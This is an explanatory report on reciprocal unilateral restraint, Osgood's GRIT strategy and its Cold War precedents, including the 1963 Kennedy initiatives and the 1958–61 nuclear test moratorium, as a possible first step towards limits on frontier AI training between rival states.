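# Reciprocal unilateral restraint as a first step towards formal limits on frontier AI

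## Treaties, parallel pledges and frontier AI: the background

Reciprocal unilateral restraint is a way for two rivals to limit a dangerous technology without signing an agreement. One side voluntarily stops or caps an activity, announces the limit and invites the other to match it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this with nuclear weapons several times between 1958 and 1992, and treaties followed some of those exchanges. The idea is now relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. American and Chinese companies compete to build these models, both governments see them as a strategic advantage, and no treaty limits what either country may train.

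### Three kinds of limit

In international law, a treaty is any binding agreement between states or international organisations. In American practice, the word covers only agreements that a member of the executive branch negotiates and signs, two-thirds of the Senate approves, and the President then ratifies (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Treaties in this narrower sense make up less than 7 percent of American international agreements since the Second World War era.

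Most US international agreements other than treaties are executive agreements, which bind the country in international law without a two-thirds Senate vote. The President needs authority for them from an earlier treaty, a statute or Article II of the Constitution, which sets out presidential power. How much the President can do under Article II alone is disputed, and the courts have said little about it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

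A politically binding pledge is a government's public promise that nobody can enforce in law. Governments often negotiate the wording of such pledges together, but no legislature has to vote on the result. Every legal justification for a non-binding text that the State Department had published by July 2026 relied on Article II of the Constitution alone. These texts included a June 2026 memorandum with Iran and a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI. Such instruments are attractive because, as the United States told the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, in 2025, they allow political commitments "with minimal procedural or other requirements". Since 2022 the State Department has had to send the more important ones to Congress. The law exempts texts that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, and this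 exemption could cover some pledges on military technology.

Reciprocal unilateral measures do not require a negotiated text. Each side decides to adopt a limit in response to the other's, and one leader can make that decision alone. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, defines a unilateral initiative as a step by one state, or a group of them, to reduce or eliminate weapons "without necessarily demanding reciprocal action". It may be only a declaration or a change in what armed forces do, and it may be temporary or permanent. For AI, the term needs a slightly broader meaning, because companies can restrain themselves too and the limits would apply to an activity more than an arsenal. The most familiar kind of unilateral measure is a moratorium, a declared halt that whoever declared it can end.

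A pledge and a pair of parallel measures are more alike than they seem, because a president who publicly announces a halt has also made a political promise. But parallel measures lack a common text. Two governments that agreed on wording can later argue about whether an act fits it. With parallel measures, each government has only its own wording, and the two versions may not describe the same thing.

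The obvious advantage of going without a treaty is speed. In the autumn of 1991, Moscow answered an American announcement of cuts in short-range nuclear weapons in little more than a week. A government can adjust its own measure without reopening a negotiation, and can use it to remove an obstacle in stalled talks. Bidgood and Revill also stress that parallel measures let each side pick a limit that suits its own forces. Negotiators tend to want matching limits, which are awkward when the two sides have different forces. Similarly, a country with many advanced chips and a country with few might each give up something different.

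This looseness also has drawbacks. The side that moves first has no promise of a reply, and rivals have often dismissed such moves as propaganda. There is usually no agreed way to check compliance, and a state can drop a limit as quickly as it adopted it. Russia declared in 2019 that it would not deploy intermediate-range missiles, and by March 2026 that moratorium was over. Dmitry Stefanovich, who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks it still slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat while it lasted. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test because nobody outside Moscow knows what Russia would have deployed otherwise.

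### Why rivals race when both might prefer not to

Two states can both want to be left in peace and still arm against each other. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this problem, the security dilemma, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid a neighbour's coast and cut off its trade, whatever Britain's intentions. A government also cannot bind its successors, so even a rival who trusts today's leaders has to worry about the next ones.

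Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to show the same trap with numbers. Two sides, A and B, each choose between holding back and racing, without knowing what the other will choose. The scores below are the conventional ones, and higher scores are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

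If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Repetition can change this. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, explain that cooperation can hold if the players do not know when the game will end and care enough about later rounds, because each can then punish the other for cheating. Suppose, using the table's values, that each round is followed by another with probability *w*, and that B responds to any cheating by racing in every later round. If A holds back throughout, it expects 3/(1 − *w*) in total. If it cheats, it gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is better for A whenever *w* is greater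 than one half. If B needs three rounds to notice, A gets the 5 three times before the punishment starts, and restraint is better only if *w* is above roughly 0.8. Slow detection can therefore undo a bargain that would hold with quick detection, even if neither side's preferences change.

The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against 62 rivals whose designers had been able to study the first tournament. Dina Zinnes argued in 1980 that the evidence for real states behaving this way was mixed, and thirty years later Crescenzi and colleagues still treated the question as an open puzzle.

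It also matters whether the prisoner's dilemma is the right game. Jervis compared it with the stag hunt, in which both sides most prefer mutual restraint and the only reason to race is fear that the other side will. A government is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would rather take a lead over a rival that had stopped, and in a stag hunt if it would rather both stopped. The stag hunt is much easier to solve, because the government needs only reassurance that its rival will stop too. Planners sometimes overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which considered what would happen if Britain built one alone, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and concluded that Britain should build.

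Of the four outcomes, Jervis thought that the 0, the payoff for being cheated, did the most damage. A state that can survive being cheated can hold back, see what the other side does and still recover if it is cheated. People disagree about whether their own state is in that position. American opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb believed that their country could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time, while the programme's supporters thought that a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Much of the argument over AI is a similar disagreement about whether it is safe to let a rival get ahead.

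*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that a state which wants only security must often make itself more vulnerable to prove it. A step that carries no risk proves nothing, because a state with bad intentions could take it too. A costly signal, one that such a state would be unlikely to send, is better evidence, but it leaves the sender exposed if the rival turns out to be hostile. The first step therefore has to be large enough to be credible but small enough that the state could survive a hostile response.

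### Watching a rival, with and without its consent

Whether a state can survive being cheated depends partly on how soon it finds out. National technical means are a state's own methods of watching a rival without needing its permission, such as satellites, seismometers and signals intelligence. In cooperative monitoring, the rival agrees to let inspectors in, accept shared sensors or hand over data. Unilateral measures usually come without cooperative monitoring, as Bidgood and Revill point out, so the other side has to rely on its own national technical means.

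In demonstrative verification, the side that is holding back offers evidence that no agreement obliges it to give, for instance by opening an idle site to visitors. Bidgood and Revill advise any state that takes a unilateral step to show publicly that it has kept its word, whether or not its rival has matched the step or even believes it. This is quick and inexpensive, but the side offering the evidence chooses what to show, so visitors to one site learn nothing about the sites they are not shown.

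How much a state can detect on its own depends on the activity. Seismometers in other countries can pick up an underground nuclear explosion. A computer calculation produces no comparable signal, and a data centre looks much the same from above whatever its chips are working on.

### Frontier AI and the argument about its pace

Companies make frontier models in training runs, which use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers call this calculation compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Using a finished model, which the industry calls inference, also takes compute.

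Chips are physical and countable, so compute is a natural thing to limit. But progress also depends on how well researchers use the chips, and AI models now do part of the research. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that several leading companies report that AI writes most of their new code. No disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. It is unclear how much AI speeds up the research, in part because the companies do not report this systematically.

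The best outside attempt to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development came in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, a leading American AI company, with access to internal data and about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

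*Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional, 2026), written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, responds to METR. It argues that AI helping people to build better AI is as ordinary as smiths using iron to make more and better iron, and calls this "weak" recursion. "Strong" recursion, in which a system plans and builds its successor on its own, would be new, but the writer sees almost no evidence of it. The writer objects that METR ruled out only training compute. Companies have also expanded inference compute enormously, and AI-written code and AI-designed experiments run on it. The writer's employer has a stake in the answer, but the point about inference is fair.

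The prospects for restraint depend heavily on how much AI is speeding up its own development, which is disputed. If the effect is strong, a few months of secret work produce a larger lead, and a cap on training compute leaves more of the progress unrestricted. A weaker effect leaves more time to detect cheating and respond to it.

METR's study also shows how awkward verification may be. Although Anthropic had invited the examination, it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, but readers must take them largely on trust. The problem would be worse between two hostile governments, because the data that would prove one side's restraint might also help the other catch up.

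In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, any early limit will have to come without a signed treaty. Can rivals match each other's restraint before they sign one, and could either tell whether the other was holding back?

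## Osgood's GRIT: the rules and the evidence for them

Charles Osgood was a psychologist at the University of Illinois, best known for his work on how people attach meaning to words. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he asked how either Cold War superpower could take a first step towards disarmament. The two sides did not trust each other enough to sign a treaty, and they had little reason to start trusting each other as long as they kept arming.

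Osgood thought that Washington and Moscow were each waiting while trying to force the other to make concessions, and that the arms race fed itself because every threat provoked an equally threatening answer. He reasoned that concessions might be reciprocated too. He called his strategy Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, or GRIT, and summed it up as "an arms race in reverse". According to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a Seattle magazine that printed six of his original rules, he expected GRIT to serve the same ends as negotiated disarmament and perhaps to give the negotiators the momentum they lacked.

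### The rules

Osgood revised his rules over the years. In a 2021 article on using GRIT between the United States and Russia, the arms control researcher Sarah Bidgood points out that the ten he published in 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first. The list below combines the early and late versions. The examples and some of the reasoning are illustrations that do not come from Osgood.

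1. Announce the general intention. Before it does anything else, the government declares that it is starting a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Without this declaration, a rival that sees a regiment leave the border can put it down to a budget cut.

2. Name each step before taking it. The rival then knows what to look for and can compare the act with the promise. In 1962 Osgood also wanted each step to be unpredictable until the announcement, presumably so that the rival could not dismiss it in advance.

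3. Invite a reply, but do not demand a particular one. Osgood argued that a very tense rival will see almost any specific demand as asking too much. An open invitation also lets the rival choose a concession that it can afford.

4. Carry out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. If the government waits for a promise, the step becomes an offer in a negotiation, and the two sides are back in the waiting game.

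5. Keep going for a considerable time without an answer. A suspicious rival will probably take the first concession for a trick. It is harder to explain away a fifth.

6. Make the steps open to checking. A rival that does not believe the government's words may still believe what it can see for itself. An empty barracks near the border is therefore worth more than an unverifiable promise not to use it.

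7. Vary the steps. Osgood wanted cultural, scientific, economic, political and legal initiatives as well as military ones, and he wanted them in different parts of the world. A government that kept cutting the same force in the same place would soon be weak there.

8. Scale the risk to the reply. The first steps should be large enough to notice but too small to endanger the country. The government takes a bigger one only after the rival has answered.

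9. Keep the ability to retaliate. The country must be able to survive if the rival turns out to be hostile, and the rival must know that it can.

10. Answer exploitation in proportion. If the rival takes advantage, the government responds firmly enough to show that it is not weak, but not so harshly that it ends the process. Then it goes back to its programme.

The fifth and eighth rules are compatible if the government repeats small steps when its rival does not respond and saves larger ones for when it does. They look contradictory because one requires the government to continue without a reply and the other requires it to wait for one. In *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, the Harvard nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn (2023) thinks that the willingness to continue without a reply most justifies the acronym.

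Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states whom Bidgood cites, raises a serious objection to the eighth rule. The temptation to cheat grows with the stakes, and GRIT cannot guarantee that a rival that cooperates on small steps will cooperate on large ones. A clever, hostile rival would reciprocate each small step and then cheat on the large one. The costly signals described in the previous section are meant to distinguish such a rival from a peaceful one, but small steps are designed to require little sacrifice, and replying to them requires little too. Osgood relies on the ability to retaliate for protection, which works only if no step is large enough to threaten that ability.

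Another objection concerns the theory behind the rules. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, written in the mid-1960s, Horowitz called the idea "a strategy in search of a theory". He was sympathetic to disarmament but thought its advocates too readily assumed that the American and Soviet systems were growing more alike, that officials under stress would respond reasonably to a reasonable gesture, and that workers in arms factories would support a policy that threatened their jobs. He saw the Cold War as a conflict of national interests that goodwill alone could not resolve.

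The objection matters because GRIT works by reducing mistrust. It can help two governments that are in a stag hunt, but not if one of them would rather race than see both sides stop, because fear is not what keeps that government racing. Game theorists call this deadlock. In 1985 work reviewed by Crescenzi and colleagues, George Downs and colleagues found that reciprocal strategies do not help in deadlock. A government can sometimes escape it by linking the arms question to something else the rival wants, such as trade. Osgood's rule about varying the steps allows this, although he proposed it for other reasons.

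### Tit-for-tat and the misread move

Tit-for-tat also rewards restraint and punishes cheating, and it is much simpler than GRIT, but it depends on seeing the other side's moves correctly. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat for ten rounds with the scores used earlier. Both hold back in round 3, but A's intelligence service wrongly reports that B raced.

| Round | A | B | A's score | B's score |
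|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds back | holds back | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | holds back | holds back | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | holds back | holds back (A thinks B raced) | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | races | holds back | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | holds back | races | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | races | holds back | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | holds back | races | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | races | holds back | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | holds back | races | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | races | holds back | 5 | 0 |
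| Total | | | 29 | 24 |

In round 4, A races as punishment for something that never happened. In round 5, B copies A's racing, while A returns to restraint because it saw B hold back in round 4. They then take turns punishing each other. Each believes it is only responding, and neither has any way to stop. Without the mistake, both would have scored 30.

A second mistake can make things worse. If A misreads B's restraint again in round 6, both sides race from round 7 onwards and finish with 23 and 18. Similarly, Axelrod and Robert Keohane, another political scientist, thought that the détente of the 1970s, a period of calmer relations between the superpowers, collapsed partly because each government concluded that the other was exploiting its restraint.

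GRIT is a set of guidelines, not an exact formula, so it can be applied to the same ten rounds in more than one way. In one reasonable version, A responds to the supposed cheating by racing once, in round 4, and announces that this is its whole response and that it will hold back again in round 5. B does not copy this because it is following its own announced programme. Both hold back from round 5, and the totals are 32 for A and 27 for B. B is still worse off because of A's error, but the error lowers their combined total by 1 point instead of 7.

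This patience is a disadvantage against a rival that races in every round. Tit-for-tat loses the first round 5 to 0 and then races too, so after ten rounds it has lost 14 to 9. A GRIT player that holds back for three rounds before giving up loses 22 to 7. Its own score is only 2 points lower than tit-for-tat's, but the rival gains an extra 8, which matters a great deal if the two are competing for a lead. Osgood's answer is to make the first steps much smaller than the table implies, so that three unanswered ones would do little harm.

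Later game theory supports moderate forgiveness. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod reran Axelrod's tournament in 1995 with a 1 percent chance that any move would be the opposite of the one intended. Generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes lets an offence pass, did best. When errors were more frequent, contrite tit-for-tat, which does not retaliate when punished for cheating by mistake, did better.

The right amount of patience also depends on the rival. A strategy that punished only after two offences in a row would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anybody had entered it. Somebody entered it in the second tournament, and it came 24th because some of the new entries exploited it. A government deciding how long to continue its restraint without a reply faces the same problem, except that it may not know which kind of rival it has.

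GRIT also addresses a problem that tit-for-tat does not. Two players who are already racing and who copy each other's last move will race for ever unless one of them holds back while the other is still racing. Tit-for-tat does this only in its opening move, which is long past for states that have been rivals for years.

### The laboratory evidence

Psychologists and political scientists started to test strategies of this kind on volunteers, usually students, in the 1960s. In an early study, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had 70 pairs of people play the prisoner's dilemma for 300 rounds each. Players were about as likely to start by cheating as by cooperating. Cooperation then declined but later recovered, and many pairs ended up cooperating. This suggests that people can escape mutual punishment on their own if they have enough rounds, though early losses in an arms race might be harder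 to recover.

In a 1971 experiment that Crescenzi and colleagues describe, Wilson expected a more forgiving strategy to shorten the bad period. He had male students play in teams of two against what they believed was another team. In most games, the opponent was actually a colleague of Wilson's who followed one of four fixed strategies. One was tit-for-tat, and another punished each offence twice. The other two were conciliatory versions of tit-for-tat, which punished for no more than two or three rounds in a row and then tried cooperating again. Tit-for-tat drew the most cooperation, and even the harsh strategy did better than both conciliatory ones.

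That counts against forgiveness, but it is only indirect evidence about GRIT because Wilson's conciliatory strategies included no announcements. A player who saw the other side suddenly stop punishing had to guess why, and might well have concluded that it had given in. Osgood wanted governments to explain their concessions because he expected rivals to misinterpret unexplained ones.

*Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) tested something much closer to what Osgood had proposed. In the experiment, 32 groups and 32 individuals played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. Each believed they were playing against a single person, but one of four programmes determined the other player's moves. The GRIT programme opened with a general statement of intent, announced its specific choices and retaliated to some extent when exploited. A competitive programme also made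 announcements, but used them to deceive. Another played tit-for-tat and made no announcements.

Both the competitive programme and the GRIT programme included communication, so comparing them let the researchers separate the effect of talking from the effect of keeping one's word. The comparison with tit-for-tat is less clean, because GRIT differed from it in both what it announced and how it retaliated, and either difference could explain a gap in results. The samples were also small. If the researchers divided their subjects evenly, each programme faced only eight groups and eight individuals.

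Lindskold continued to run such experiments into the mid-1980s, and psychologists usually cite the work in GRIT's favour. But the game leaves out most of what makes restraint hard for governments. Players see the result of every round immediately and accurately, without relying on intelligence reports. They lose only a few points if they misjudge the other side, and they have no generals, allies or voters to persuade. Using groups as players made the experiments more realistic, since governments decide collectively, but a handful of people who have just met is still very different from a government.

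Evidence about real states is rougher, but it bears on Osgood's rules more directly. Joshua Goldstein found that great powers, including the United States and China, tended to return less than they received and mostly carried on as before. Michael Ward's 1982 study of the Cold War found that states replied to hostile acts more routinely than to friendly ones, and that the memory of conflict influenced later behaviour more than the memory of cooperation. If both are right, a single concession will usually have no visible effect, and a government would need a series of them to get noticed, which is a reason to follow Osgood's rule about persisting. The findings also suggest that replies will be smaller than the government hoped, and that one hostile act may undo several friendly ones.

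### The Kennedy experiment, 1963

The case that GRIT's supporters cite most often began on 10 June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy gave the commencement address at American University in Washington. Eight months earlier, the superpowers had come close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*, the address was notable chiefly because it asked Americans to rethink their relations with the Soviet Union. Kennedy came close to treating the Soviet Union as an equal, and suggested that the United States might share the blame for the Cold War. He hoped that Soviet leaders would become more enlightened, and added, "I believe we can help them do it."

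He combined this general statement with a specific step, halting American nuclear tests in the atmosphere for as long as other countries did not test there either. This carried little risk, because American scientists could keep testing underground and the President could resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union did.

The Soviet government stopped jamming Western radio so that its citizens could hear the speech on Voice of America, and both *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed the full text. Five days after the speech, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly. The Soviet Union also paused its nuclear tests, although Bunn notes that it did not formally announce this. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. Within about six weeks, their negotiators had finished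 the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

Over the following months, each government also announced, outside any treaty, that it would make less plutonium and uranium for weapons, spend less on its armed forces and pull some troops back from the front line in Central Europe. The governments consulted each other informally before each announcement, but did not negotiate the details or verify the cuts. Khrushchev called this approach "a policy of reciprocal example".

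The sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave the exchange its usual name in an article called *The Kennedy Experiment*. On his account, the policy ran into trouble in the autumn of 1963 because it was working too well. The Soviet government had begun to make its own initiatives as well as reply to American ones. If Washington did not respond, it would spoil the new mood, but if it did, it would be following Moscow's lead. West Germany and other allies were objecting increasingly bitterly, and the Administration thought that public hopes were running too high. With an election year approaching, it did not want further accommodation.

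In *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), an article for Harvard's Belfer Center, Bunn says he thinks Etzioni missed part of the story, because the exchange of initiatives continued under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson. If so, the experiment slowed in late 1963 but did not end then. Both accounts may be partly right, since a government can become wary of a public thaw and still keep making quiet cuts that suit it.

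It is also disputed whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn states that Kennedy was familiar with the book. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, recalled that he himself had not heard of GRIT until many years later, and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Bidgood found the book listed in two boxes of Kennedy's papers, one of which records a copy sent by a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, but this shows only that the book reached the White House. Osgood did not join an advisory board of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency until 1964. If Bundy's memory was accurate, the two governments did something resembling GRIT in 1963 without deliberately trying it out.

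### What else could explain the thaw

An alternative explanation is that both leaders already wanted a deal. The sociologist Louis Kriesberg (1984), in *Social theory and the de-escalation of international conflict*, writes that Khrushchev had privately indicated before the speech that he was interested in a test ban and wanted Kennedy to make an opening gesture. If so, both sides were expecting Kennedy's announcement, which made it less of a risk. It still gave Khrushchev something public to respond to, but it is weak evidence of how a distrustful rival would react to a concession it had not requested.

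Several other factors pushed in the same direction. The Soviet Union was breaking with China, and Kriesberg argues that this made a test ban easier to accept and even attractive, as a way of putting pressure on Beijing. Fallout from the tests had led to protests. Western and Soviet scientists had been discussing the technical problems at informal meetings for years, so the negotiators already had possible solutions. The missile crisis may have mattered most. It had frightened both leaders and shown them how little they could gain from threats, which could explain both Kennedy's speech and Khrushchev's response.

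Kriesberg does not claim that any one of these was the cause. He argues that when a dozen conditions all favour the same result, it is hard to tell which were essential and which merely happened to be present. He concludes that skill or goodwill can achieve an accommodation only if the underlying conflict already allows one.

He also compared 1963 with other attempts to reduce tension, which is more informative than the single case. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt made the dramatic gesture of flying to Jerusalem in 1977, and a peace treaty with Israel followed in 1979. Sadat's 1971 peace proposal had no comparable gesture and failed, as did the American attempt to open missile talks in 1967. But the 1955 treaty that ended the occupation of Austria and the 1972 arms agreements came about without a dramatic opening gesture. And in 1979 the Soviet Union made a show of withdrawing some troops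 from East Germany but did not get the response it wanted.

A gesture was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, though Kriesberg thought it helped. Open gestures rarely failed in his cases, but he had chosen most of those cases because tension did fall, which makes gestures look more successful than they were. He acknowledged that initiatives often go unanswered, and that it is easy to find more failed attempts than successful ones in both the American–Soviet and the Egyptian–Israeli conflicts.

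One set of figures in his article fits poorly with the usual story of 1963. Edward Azar, who compiled a large database of international events, rated how cooperative or hostile states' actions towards each other were. American actions towards the Soviet Union were on balance cooperative in 1963 and 1964, but Soviet actions towards the United States were not in either year. The measure is crude, and a yearly total could hide a real improvement after June. Still, the figures suggest that the reciprocity was less even than a list of matching steps implies.

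### How much support this adds up to

The evidence is strongest for the beginning of Osgood's sequence. The events of 1963 fit the idea that a public statement and a specific, low-risk step can quickly start an exchange when the rival is already inclined to join in. Laboratory games are at least a fair test of whether people respond to a player who announces moves and then carries them out. Neither comes close to showing that GRIT can change the mind of a rival that prefers to race.

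The middle of the sequence, where each side takes larger risks as the other responds, has hardly been tested. The initiatives of 1963 and 1964 did not escalate in this way. Neither country gave up anything it could not later resume, and the Clinton St. Quarterly judged many of the gestures more psychological than strategic. Wheeler's worry about a rival that cooperates while the stakes are low therefore remains unresolved. The experiments cannot settle it either, because the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma stayed the same for all 30 rounds.

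Kennedy did not have to follow Osgood's rule about persisting without a reply, because Khrushchev answered within days. A proper test of the rule would need a government that kept making concessions while its rival kept racing. The closest case was in 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and the United States continued its own.

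## What holds a pause together and what ends it: the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

Gorbachev's halt had a precedent. From November 1958 to September 1961 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out no nuclear weapons tests, although none of them had signed anything that forbade it. Meanwhile, they negotiated in Geneva over a treaty to make the halt permanent. Then the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb almost immediately.

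### How the pause began

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), nearly twice what its designers expected. Its radioactive fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Protests against testing grew in many countries, and President Dwight Eisenhower complained to his advisers that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

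On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was stopping all its tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just completed an unusually intense series, and the Americans were about to start one called Hardtack I. If the United States had accepted at once, it would have given up the results of Hardtack I after the Soviet Union had collected its own. Eisenhower complained to Khrushchev that the promise came in bold headlines, while the small type let Soviet tests resume if the American series went ahead. According to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study for the research organisation CNA, the CIA had expected such an offer for months.

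Eisenhower went ahead with Hardtack I, but told the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, to add more tests in case he halted testing afterwards. His advisers disagreed about who would gain from a halt. The Defense Department thought it would harm the United States militarily, while James Killian, the President's science adviser, thought it would preserve an American lead. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was more concerned about opinion abroad, and asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

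Eisenhower made his offer on 22 August, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). The United States would not test for one year from the start of negotiations, which he proposed for 31 October, unless the Soviet Union tested. After that it would renew the halt a year at a time if an inspection system was working and there was progress on other arms control. Officials had also discussed a nine-month halt. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records the objection that this would look like an ordinary gap before the next American test series.

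Both sides used the remaining weeks to test as much as they could. The United States held a second series, Hardtack II, and the Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October. The Soviet Union carried out two more on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had begun.

Eisenhower could have ended the pause after the Soviet tests. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), he declared on 7 November that the tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold back "for the time being" and hoped Moscow would do the same, which it did. Under strict tit-for-tat, the United States would have answered with a test of its own, and the pause would probably have lasted less than a fortnight.

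### The experts' system

Eisenhower's offer relied on a conference of American, British, Soviet and other scientists that had met in Geneva that summer to work out how to detect secret tests. Tests in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect because they scatter radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, and they produce sound waves and radio pulses that instruments can pick up from far away. An underground test may release no debris. The main evidence is a tremor recorded by seismographs, which also record earthquakes.

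The experts proposed about 170 control posts, most of them in and around Eurasia and North America. They concluded that this network could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified sending inspectors. The underground figure was also weakly supported. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, told colleagues in December 1959 that the experts had relied largely on a single underground nuclear explosion, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*.

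### The quarrel over hidden tests

Hardtack II included underground explosions, so American scientists soon had more data. On 5 January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that the system could reliably deal with underground tests only above about 20 kilotons. Air Force analysts had concluded that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed, and that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than the experts had assumed. Both findings meant more unexplained tremors, and therefore more inspections.

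Dulles saw that Moscow would take this as a "breach of faith". The Soviet delegation refused to reopen the technical question and insisted on the experts' report as the only basis for the talks.

The Soviet delegation was partly right. The Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes "by a significant factor", as Burr and Montford put it. Soviet scientists had challenged the figure and some Air Force scientists also doubted it, but the work was so classified that the error went uncorrected for several years. Project Vela, a Pentagon research programme on detecting tests, corrected it in 1962, after the pause had ended.

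A second problem was theoretical. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, argued that a country could muffle an underground test by exploding the bomb in a very large cavity. In solid rock, the explosion crushes the surrounding rock and causes a strong tremor. In a cavity, the hot gas spreads its pressure over a much larger surface, so the tremor is weaker. George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, told Eisenhower that the method could in principle reduce the signal 200-fold, making a 100-kiloton test look like a half-kiloton one.

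Kistiakowsky then combined this with the faulty earthquake figures. He said the United States would have to inspect every Soviet tremor equivalent to half a kiloton or more, about 1,715 a year, to have a real chance of catching even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

Robert Bacher, a physicist who led a review of the question in 1959, calculated that muffling a 10-kiloton explosion would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres, which would cost 2 to 4 million dollars. A sphere of that volume is about 124 metres across. Bacher doubted that anyone would dig such a cavity, although he could find no flaw in the theory. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA, thought his agency could spot digging on that scale fairly easily. But by the end of the year Harold Brown, a scientist advising the American negotiators,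 was reporting that muffling would be much easier than people had thought.

The negotiators spent most of their effort on the number of visits that inspectors could make to Soviet territory each year. These are the offers that Burr and Montford describe, together with figures from a chronology that Time published in 1963:

| Date | United States and Britain wanted | Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
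| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | as few as 12 | 3 |
| November 1961 | as few as 12 | none |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 (Kennedy would privately have accepted 5) | 2 or 3 |

The Western figure of 20 came from a plan to visit a fifth of all unidentified tremors above a certain size, which implies about 100 of them a year. If inspectors chose at random, they would have had a 20 percent chance of visiting the site of a single secret test, and about a 67 percent chance of visiting at least one of five. With three visits a year, those chances would have been 3 percent and about 14 percent. Intelligence could have raised the odds by guiding inspectors to the most suspicious places. But they might also have visited the right place and found nothing, which Brown thought very likely.

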